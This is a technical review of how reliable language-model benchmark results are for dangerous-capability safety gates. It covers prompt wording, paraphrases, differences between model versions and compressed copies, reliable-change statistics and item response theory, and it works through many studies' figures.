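The changes were largely repeatable within a model. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split each model's MMLU-Pro attempts into two halves, the item-by-item changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Between models, the average correlation was 0.00. A question that became harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another, so an evaluator could not use one model's list of fragile questions for the next. Questions that a model answered inconsistently without context were somewhat more likely to change, but the inconsistency did not predict whether they would get easier or harder.

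Even ten tokens of nonsense had an effect. For GPT-5.4, the loss in the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Longer contexts also affected different questions. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with its changes with 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with its changes with 10,000. Real web pages, random words and earlier question-and-answer exchanges also caused instability, and the affected questions only partly overlapped.

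Reasoning reduced the effect considerably. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low brought its instability close to GPT-5.5's, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further. Instructing GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 points to 6.4.

One of their examples suggests why. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 began with the wrong option, 19. It then worked out 20 in its explanation and corrected itself, but when the nonsense was included, it stayed with 19. A model that calculates before answering is less likely to make this kind of error.

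The main figures probably overstate the effect in dangerous-capability tests, because evaluators who want to see a model's full ability would normally turn reasoning on. The experiment also left out questions that might trigger the model providers' abuse filters, including questions on biosafety and cybersecurity. It did not test agents either. Their long tasks fill the context with irrelevant text, and one changed step can affect the steps after it.

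### Paraphrased questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite benchmark questions with different sentence structures or tones, and discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether each rewrite had the same meaning as the original, and a second model to check whether the two implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the results of these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

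The study appeared in July 2026, but none of its 13 models was newer than spring 2025. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included small Llama models and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. The results are therefore better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is in current models.

Average accuracy over the paraphrases was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. For each question, Faghih and colleagues also compared a model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. The two differed on up to 23% of questions. For one small Qwen model, they differed on 23.1% of questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, although its overall accuracy was exactly the same by both methods.

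Some of those mismatches are changes from one kind of failure to another. On the two factual benchmarks, a response could count as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counted as a mismatch. For the Qwen model, the published rates imply that about 11.5% of questions changed between pass and fail, half the headline figure. On mathematics questions, where each answer was marked right or wrong, the highest mismatch rate was 23.3%, for the smallest model.

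On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 passed about 4.3% of the questions in the original wording but failed them by majority vote, and did the reverse on about 4.4%. These differences nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

The study also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one paraphrase and those it got right in every paraphrase.

| Model and benchmark | Right in every paraphrase | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one paraphrase |
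|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 69.8% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 45% of the TruthfulQA questions it had failed in their original wording. If those questions had been about building a weapon, a test with one wording would have recorded that the model could not answer them. But the gap between the outer columns depends on the number of paraphrases. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each wording would pass all eight only 66% of the time. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Qwen 3 32B from 31 points to 18, although the two rows cover somewhat different sets of questions.

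Faghih and colleagues made the models choose the most probable word at each step so that they could attribute every difference to the wording. Models on a company's servers can still vary, so a comparison needs a baseline in which the same question is repeated unchanged. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) included one when it tested how the order of answer options affects multiple-choice results. Of the models it checked this way, only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after simple repetition. Without that baseline, the changes in the other models' answers could have been mistaken for an effect of the order.

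### Parallel-forms reliability

Psychologists measure parallel-forms reliability by giving the same group two versions of a test and correlating the scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for the reliability of human tests.

Parallel-forms reliability can also be high for a group's total scores while single verdicts disagree. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 older models on five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell. A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best model. However, a safety gate compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so a lower score can change the decision even if every model keeps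 its rank.

In a November 2026 study, Mikaelson and colleagues measured test-retest and parallel-forms reliability on a single question about risk. A model chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens of an imaginary currency or nothing, with equal probability, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated the amount at which the model had no preference. They then repeated this with 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 irrelevant added sentences, and changed the order of the options, the answer format and whether the amounts appeared together or separately.

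For sampling stability, they report the standard deviation of the estimated amount when the prompt stays the same. For stability across variants, they report the largest difference between versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had standard deviations of at most 0.034 tokens, and rewriting the prompt moved their estimates by at most 0.004. Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, and its estimate moved by 0.86 across the rewrites and by 1.46 depending on whether the amounts appeared together. (The rewrite figures leave out the most variable fifth of the versions. The study's text calls Claude Opus 5 the more stable model, but higher values on these measures mean less stability.)

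The two measures are not directly comparable, because the largest difference among dozens of versions tends to exceed the standard deviation even if wording has no effect. This is less of a concern for the figure of 1.46, which comes from comparing just two conditions.

Rewording this question thus had almost no effect on three of the four frontier models, which suggests that sensitivity to wording is not universal. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the problem is phrased. They found more instability in realistic scenarios where the prompt did not specify which rule to apply. Dangerous-capability tasks often allow several approaches, so the stability found on this question may not carry over to them.

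### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

Suppose a model passes an item 90% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. If an evaluator repeats only the first prompt, the estimated pass rate will settle at 90%. The wording affects every repeat in the same way, so its effect looks like part of the item's difficulty.

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, separates these influences by varying each of them. In simplified form, the model of Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the variance of a total score from N items, V wordings and R repeats as

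Var(total) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

The second term covers wordings that make the whole test easier or harder. The third covers wordings that help on some items and hurt on others, which is how totals stay stable while individual results change. Extra repeats shrink only the last term. Extra items shrink every term except the second, which stays the same size as long as the test uses one wording.

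*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores from language-model graders. Repeated runs with the same prompt and grader had a reliability of about 0.93. The reliability of a single score was 0.74 when prompts and graders also counted as error. Five runs with one prompt raised it to 0.78, while one run with each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. These numbers are illustrative because the size of each influence was an input to the simulation.

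Lowering the temperature makes this problem harder to see. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a grader that always gives the same score for the same prompt. The grader's repeat reliability is a perfect 1.000, even if changing the instructions would change its scores.

Changing the prompt wording can have little effect on the total score of a large test. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean. Most of the rest came from the choice of questions and from differences between models. At a gate, the questions and the model are fixed, so wording would account for most of the small variance that remains. A shift of a point or two matters only for a model close to the threshold.

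Wording matters more when a short test with a fixed prompt is used to estimate what a model could do for an attacker. Like the items, the prompt is then only a sample, drawn from all the requests an attacker might make. For agents, Messing treats the harness, the software that supplies the system prompt and tools, as part of the wording. A dozen challenges run in one harness are therefore only one version of the test, even with hundreds of attempts at each.

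An evaluator can reduce this problem by spreading the same number of attempts across different wordings. Suppose a model fails an item every time in nine of ten plausible wordings and passes it 60% of the time in the tenth. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, while one attempt with each of the ten wordings has a 60% chance. The expected pass rate is 6% either way, but under the any-success rule the second plan is six times as likely to show that the model can solve the item.

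## Successive model versions with nearly equal scores

The model that a developer evaluates is not always the one it releases. The developer may train the evaluated snapshot further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it with a new version a few months later. Even if the new version's total score is close to the old one's, the two versions may differ in what they can do.

Researchers working on image classifiers found the problem with that assumption before language models became common. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of such items in the test. According to *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), negative flips occur even between models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. *MUSCLE* (2024) also found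 negative flips in language model updates, and more of them when average performance improved less.

Studies of successive model versions usually compare one answer per item from each version, so they cannot distinguish lasting changes in item results from the changes that occur when the same model is run twice on the same test.

### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, made that separation with the Reliable Change Index, a tool from clinical psychology. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax introduced it in 1991 to judge whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error could explain. Cacioli applied it to test items instead of patients. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave every item a pass rate between 0 and 1. The questions were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli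 compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The calculation begins with the reliability r of a version's pass rates. Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers to each item into two random sets of five, compared the pass rates in the two sets across items, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to convert the result into the reliability of all ten answers. The standard error of measurement for that version is

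SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r)

where SD(p) is the standard deviation of the pass rates across items. The errors of the old and new versions combine into

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

and the index for item i is the change in its pass rate divided by that combined error:

RCIᵢ = (pᵢ,new − pᵢ,old) / S_diff

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

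Llama 3 had a reliability of 0.973 and a standard error of 0.058, and Llama 3.1 had 0.966 and 0.062, so S_diff is √(0.058² + 0.062²), or 0.085. If Llama 3 answered a question correctly five times out of ten and Llama 3.1 seven times, the index is 0.2/0.085, or 2.35, which counts as a reliable improvement. A difference of one correct answer gives 1.18, which does not count.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
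|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| No reliable change, share of all 2,000 items | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Items left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved, share of items left | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably worsened, share of items left | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| Median shift in pass rate among changed items | 50 points | 90 points |

Gains and losses also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it worsened on in economics, law and psychology, but in physics it had only 0.66 improvements for every deterioration. Qwen 3 improved overall in physics, economics and psychology but worsened in law, where it had 0.80 improvements for every deterioration. A user who chose either new version for its higher total score could have ended up with a model that was worse in one subject.

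### What survives the limits of the method

Cacioli excluded items that both versions always passed or both always failed, which removed 52% of the items for Llama and 67% for Qwen. This inflates the shares of changed items, because an item that both versions always failed could have improved but didn't. The shares of the full benchmark are fairer. For Llama, 11.0% of all items improved and 10.3% worsened, and for Qwen, 15.3% improved and 12.7% worsened.

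The index also uses the same error for every item, which is too small for items of middling difficulty. If the pass probability is 0.5 for both versions, the difference between two ten-answer pass rates has a standard deviation of 0.224, more than twice the 0.085 in the formula. Such an item would shift by two or more answers in about half of comparisons, and each shift would be classified as a reliable change under the index. Cacioli considers the single error conservative because separate errors for easy and hard items flagged even more changes, but that does not make it conservative for items of middling difficulty.

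The larger shifts are much harder to attribute to chance. An item whose pass probability stays at 0.5, the noisiest case, shifts by five or more answers in only 4% of comparisons. Even if all 952 Llama items were like that, about 40 would shift that far, but at least 213 did. For Qwen, where the median shift was nine answers out of ten, chance does not plausibly explain most of the changes.

The exact Llama counts are less certain. The shares of the 952 remaining items imply that 591 items changed, while the shares of the full benchmark imply 426. The two counts should match, because none of the excluded items can have changed. The difference would make sense if one count required a shift of two answers and the other a shift of three. If 591 is correct, 70.4% of all items showed no reliable change, instead of 78.7%.

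Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear by chance. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts was 299, just below the 306 improvements and above the 254 deteriorations. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changed items would give the same limit, so the shuffle seems to have swapped all ten answers to an item together, which can reverse a change but cannot remove it. Such a test shows whether one direction outnumbers the other but reveals little about whether the items changed. A count below the limit is therefore little evidence that the deteriorations are noise. Llama's limit of 229 fits a coin toss over 426 items. The counts for those items, 220 and 206, are both below it, but Cacioli compared it with the larger counts, 321 and 270.

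Regression toward the mean accounts for part of the pattern. Of the 454 Llama items with the lowest starting pass rates, 163 improved and none worsened, while of the 187 with the highest, 105 worsened and none improved. Items at either extreme can move in only one direction, and some were there because of luck in the first ten answers. Cacioli argues that regression cannot explain why one model family declined in physics and the other in law, since it should affect both families' results in a subject the same way. The argument is reasonable, but the statistical association between subject and direction of change was weak in both families.

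For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared single answers at temperature zero. This comparison showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 items that the index classified as changed. The single answers differed on 329 items, and the index classified 83 (25%) of these as unchanged. The study's abstract gives the 25% as a share of unchanged items, but the 83 items are about 5% of those. The 42% probably overstates the share of real changes that a single comparison misses, because the index flags too many middling items as changed.

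### The same pattern in frontier models

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) repeated the comparison in August 2026 with larger samples and stronger models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. The questions came from SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge; Omni-MATH hard, which consists of olympiad mathematics; and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of items.

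The table shows the four comparisons in which the total moved by less than 2.5 points.

| Update and benchmark | Change in total (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

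All nine comparisons showed both improvements and deteriorations. To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the two versions' 100 answers to each item and randomly reassigned them between the two. This removes any real difference between versions, and no changes then met their criteria for reliability.

They also drew one answer per version at random, as an ordinary comparison would. The nine comparisons contained 202 reliable deteriorations. The single answers went from right to wrong in 87 of these cases, did not change in 105 and went from wrong to right in 10. In total, the single answers went from right to wrong 175 times, so only half of these changes were reliable deteriorations. A developer who keeps item-level results from one run of each version therefore has an unreliable list of what the update changed.

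Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models passed many items only some of the time. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro questions they tried were like this, so a test that the models have nearly mastered would show fewer changes in item results. A test of an emerging dangerous skill is probably more like the benchmarks they chose.

Some losses also came from formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored surface formatting. In a test of dangerous capabilities, strict grading could make a new version look less capable when it only follows the required format less reliably.

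Two other studies, on different kinds of work, found that newer models improved overall but got worse in some cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged the relevance of search results better overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. *AutoLab* (2026) tested agents on 36 long research and engineering tasks and found that MiMo v2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor overall but worse at programming graphics chips. Neither study has a repeated-run baseline as thorough as Xu and Wu's.

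### Compressed copies of one model

Compression is a cleaner test because the original model and its compressed copy share the same training. The most common method, quantization, stores the model's internal numbers with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong.

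When compression changes a model's answers, the losses and gains in correct answers roughly balance. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. The gap is smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. With one 4-bit scheme, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. On a four-option test where the original model scored 60%, it would lose 3.0 points at those rates. If a third of the changed wrong answers became correct, it would regain about 1.8 points. The total score would fall by 1.2 points, while 4.8% of the items would switch between right and wrong.

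Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips also occur without compression, so a flip count alone doesn't prove damage. They propose McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two models disagree. Let b be the number of items that only the original passes and c the number that only the compressed copy passes. If compression did no net harm, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. If b is 60 and c is 40, the chance of a b at least that large is about 3%. The test can confirm accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

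The objection is right about flip counts without a baseline, but McNemar's test only compares the number of items lost with the number gained. If the copy loses 50 items and gains 50 others, the test shows no sign of harm, even though the two models may differ in what they can do.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how common such exchanges are, using public records of 1,707 comparisons between an original and a compressed model. The median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that changed was 12.0%. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models passed different items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model failed 34 that the original had passed and passed 34 that the original had failed. For newer compressed releases from one vendor, the median share of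 items that changed was lower, at 4.8%, but the net change shrank in proportion. These counts include any ordinary run-to-run flips.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None of the sources had set a tolerance in advance, and none had released item-level results for the relevant tasks, so no outsider could check which items had changed.

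*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined where the flips begin by comparing 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, one token at a time. The share of positions at which a copy preferred a different next token was close to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. Developers could use this distance to estimate how much a copy's behavior has shifted, but not to identify which tasks it has gained or lost the ability to do.

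### The tested snapshot and the released model

The total limits how much two versions can differ, and the limit is loosest when scores are low. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of items that both get right is between max(0, 2α − 1) and α. Two versions that each score 95% must therefore have at least 90% of the items correct in common, while two that each solve 5 of 20 attack tasks may have no solved tasks in common. Equal totals don't guarantee more overlap than this minimum, although real versions overlap far more, as the GPT results show.

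Item results can also change within a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models at several checkpoints during fine-tuning. For up to 25% of the benchmark questions, a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but failed at the end. Part of this is chance, because every additional checkpoint gives the model another try. Even so, an early checkpoint and the finished model may each solve tasks that the other fails.

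Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for lucky guesses when they count such losses. On a test with k options, they estimate the share of items that go from right to wrong by guessing alone as

F_chance = (1 − a_old)(1 − a_new) / (k − 1)

where a_old and a_new are the two accuracies. For a four-option test on which both versions score 60%, this is 5.3% of the items. They also caution that a lost item need not mean lost knowledge, since the model may still know the answer but no longer produce it in response to the same prompt. An attacker with a better prompt might recover it.

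Research on model updates focuses on tasks where the new version does worse, because users depend on what already works. Improvements matter more when checking whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the total IFBench score fell by 2.0 points, but results reliably improved on 10.7% of the items. If results on a test of cyberattack skills changed in the same way, the released model could score lower than the earlier snapshot and still complete attack steps that the snapshot could not.

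Google and Anthropic have both used evaluation results from one model version for another. If a rule is based on the average success rate, a precise new total score for the released model would be enough to apply it, but assessing a single alarming task requires repeated attempts on that model.

A short test can't easily show that two versions' totals are nearly equal. By Singh's formula, a test needs about 1,855 items to show with 80% power that the totals differ by less than 2 points, if 12% of item results change between versions. With 50 items and the same rate of change, the test could show only that the totals differ by less than about 12 points.

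## Item response theory and equal scores with different items passed

Two models can pass the same number of items without passing the same ones. Item response theory (IRT) can help determine whether that difference is evidence of unequal ability. It predicts each pass or fail result from the test-taker's ability and up to three properties of the item. IRT's simplest formula always gives equal ability estimates for equal totals, but its other formulas can give different ones.

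### Formulas with one, two and three item parameters

All the formulas use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0:

logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The one-parameter formula, or Rasch model, takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published his work on it in 1960. It makes the pass probability depend on the gap between ability θ and the item's difficulty bᵢ:

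Pᵢ = logistic(θ − bᵢ)

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The pass probability rises to 73% when ability is one unit, called a logit, above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two logits above.

The two-parameter formula adds the item's discrimination aᵢ, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

Pᵢ = logistic(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

At one unit above the difficulty, the pass probability is 88% if the discrimination is 2 and only 62% if it is 0.5. The three-parameter formula also includes the chance gᵢ of passing by guessing, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options:

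Pᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) logistic(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

### When the total contains everything about ability

Passing a hard item might seem to deserve more credit than passing an easy one. In the Rasch model it doesn't. Suppose a test has one item of difficulty −1 and one of difficulty +1, and a model passes exactly one of them. The two possible patterns have this ratio of probabilities:

P(easy item only) / P(hard item only) = e^(θ − (−1)) / e^(θ − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

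Passing only the easy item is about seven times as likely as passing only the hard one at every level of ability, so the ability estimate is the same whichever of the two the model passed. Passing the hard item is stronger evidence of high ability than passing the easy one, but failing the easy item offsets this exactly because it is stronger evidence of low ability than failing the hard one.

The same holds for a test of any length. With xᵢ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and S for the total number of passes, the probability of a whole set of verdicts is

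e^(θS) × e^(−Σ bᵢxᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

Only the first factor contains both the verdicts and θ, and it depends on the verdicts only through S. S is therefore a sufficient statistic for ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* concludes that a benchmark's average score completely summarizes ability only if the Rasch model fits the data.

In the two-parameter formula, the factor e^(θS) becomes e^(θ Σ aᵢxᵢ). The sufficient statistic is now the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. The best estimate of ability is the value of θ at which this weighted sum equals its expected value:

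Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ

Suppose four items have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that passes only the first two has a sum of 4 when items are weighted by discrimination. The expected weighted sum is 4 × logistic(2θ) + logistic(0.5θ), which reaches 4 at θ ≈ +0.86, so the model's estimated ability is about +0.86. A model that passes only the last two has a weighted sum of 1 and an estimated ability of about −0.86. Both models have a total score of 2, so the Rasch model would give both an ability of 0.

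Four items are too few to make that gap reliable. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the test's information, which is the sum of aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) over the items. The standard error is 0.93 for each model, so the gap of 1.72 is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the gap.

### Whether the weights matter in practice

Real test items differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formulas to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved one measure of fit on a single benchmark.

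Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the two-parameter formula to six benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons. WMDP had the greatest relative variation in discrimination of the six, so a few of its items accounted for most of the separation between models.

Even so, the ability estimates ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00 on the six benchmarks. When models differ widely in ability, a model that passes more items usually has the higher weighted sum too. The weights mainly affect comparisons between models with close totals.

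Another reason IRT can make small score differences look large is that its logistic scale stretches differences close to 0 and 1. Spagliardi and colleagues report that safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to abilities nearly five units apart. Most of that gap comes from the stretching, since the log-odds of the two scores differ by 3.8. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a real difference that the raw scores also show.

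The discrimination estimates are also less reliable than the difficulty estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves. On one benchmark, AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. When the fit included an assumption that pulls extreme values towards typical ones, the items kept 68%.

Translation also changes the estimates. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They measured how similar the order of the items was across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every language). Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Within a single language, separate halves of the models gave similar estimates, so a shortage of data does not explain the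 low agreement. An evaluator who uses IRT weights to rank two models with equal totals therefore relies on item properties that can change with the wording.

### Dangerous knowledge and the guessing parameter

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how far a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It tests what the model knows, whether it keeps refusing under pressure and how usable its harmful answers are, but uses IRT only for the knowledge part. In that part, twelve commercial models each answered 3,773 four-option questions, 304 about specifically hazardous knowledge and the rest about general science.

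The formula gives every item a discrimination of 1 and a guessing chance of 0.25:

Pᵢ = 0.25 + 0.75sᵢ, where sᵢ = logistic(θ − bᵢ)

Jin and colleagues write that two models with identical totals get different ability estimates when they pass different items, "precisely because the items differ in difficulty". The explanation is incomplete, because the Rasch model also has items of different difficulty and still gives equal totals equal abilities. The guessing parameter makes the difference. The best estimate of ability solves

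Σ (sᵢ/Pᵢ)(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

so a pass on item i has weight sᵢ/Pᵢ. Without guessing, Pᵢ equals sᵢ and every weight is 1. With a guessing chance of 0.25, the weights fall as items get harder:

| Item, relative to the model's ability | Logistic term s | Pass probability P | Weight s/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.963 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.31 |

A pass on a hard item counts for less because it is more likely to be a lucky guess. If two models have the same total score, the one that passed the easier items therefore gets the higher ability estimate.

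The effect can be extreme on a short test. With two items of difficulty −2 and +2, a model that passes only the easy one gets an ability estimate of about −0.19. For a model that passes only the hard one, the estimate falls without limit, because pure guessing explains that pattern better than any amount of knowledge. Without the guessing parameter, both models would get an estimate of 0.

On the long FUSE test, ranking models by estimated ability instead of score reversed only two pairs in biology and none in chemistry. Claude Opus 4 scored 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4%, but their abilities were −0.286 and −0.370. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.7%, but their abilities were 0.820 and 0.773. Both gaps in ability are smaller than one standard error, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.16 logits, so neither is evidence that the lower-scoring model knows more.

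The difficulties are themselves coarse, because they come from the pass rates of the same twelve models. An item's difficulty is

bᵢ = ln((1 − pᵢ) / (pᵢ − 0.25))

where pᵢ is the share of the twelve that passed it. Items that three or fewer models passed all get the same maximum difficulty. With twelve models, only ten different difficulties are possible.

The choice of items had a larger effect than the choice of formula. On the 304 hazard-specific items, accuracy fell by up to 7.3 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced GPT-5.5 as the leader, although its 1.3-point lead was within the margin of error. Anyone setting a threshold for dangerous knowledge would need to specify the item set and use a fixed scale. Jin and colleagues set the average ability of the twelve models to zero, so an ability of +1 means well above that group's average and does not correspond to a fixed level of danger.

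An empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so when a provider's filter blocks a question, the result looks like missing knowledge. The ability estimate drops most when the blocked question is easy.

### What a pass probability refers to

A pass probability of one half can mean that one model would pass an item on about half of repeated attempts, or that half of the test-takers with the same ability pass it. The statistician Paul Holland distinguished these two readings in 1990.

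If ten of twenty equally able models pass an item in a single run, each model might have a pass probability of 0.5, or ten might always pass and ten always fail. A second run would change half of the verdicts on average in the first case and none in the second. The first run and the fitted curve look the same in both cases.

IRT results based on one answer per item therefore cannot predict a flip rate. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that AI models, unlike people, often respond deterministically at temperature zero, which would favour the population reading. But repeated runs have shown that hosted models can vary even at that setting, and that agents vary more. Most evaluations contain both kinds of variation to some degree, and separating them requires repeated answers to the same questions.

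With only a single run per model, an item's properties are also hard to separate from noise. Suppose every strong model can solve an item and every weak model cannot, but the grader reverses one verdict in five at random. The observed pass rate then rises only from 20% for weak models to 80% for strong ones, and the item appears to have low discrimination. An item that depends partly on some unrelated skill can produce the same shallow curve. Averaging over repeated attempts would reduce the noise in the first item's results but would not help with the second, because only the first item's verdicts would change between attempts. That difference would also show which kind of item it was.

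### Variation beyond what the curve predicts

A 2026 extension of the Rasch model uses repeated runs to measure how far models depart from the curve. The ordinary version assumes that if a model attempts an item n times, the attempts are independent and all have the pass probability P that the curve predicts. The Beta-Binomial version gives each combination of model and item its own probability q, drawn from a beta distribution with mean P. The number of passes in n attempts then has the variance

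nP(1 − P) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The concentration κ controls how close q stays to P. When κ is very large, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary version. When κ is small, a model may be much better or worse at an item than its overall ability suggests, so its attempts at that item tend to have the same result. With a single attempt, n − 1 is zero and κ disappears from the formula, so single runs provide no information about the size of the excess variation.

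Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, applied this version to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. This version fitted the data markedly better than the ordinary one. The agents' ranking barely changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters more for a safety gate than the ranking does.

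The underestimate arises because attempts at the same item are not fully independent evidence about ability. In this model, n attempts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

independent ones. If κ is 2, four attempts are worth two, and no number of attempts at one item is ever worth more than three. Treating them as independent makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

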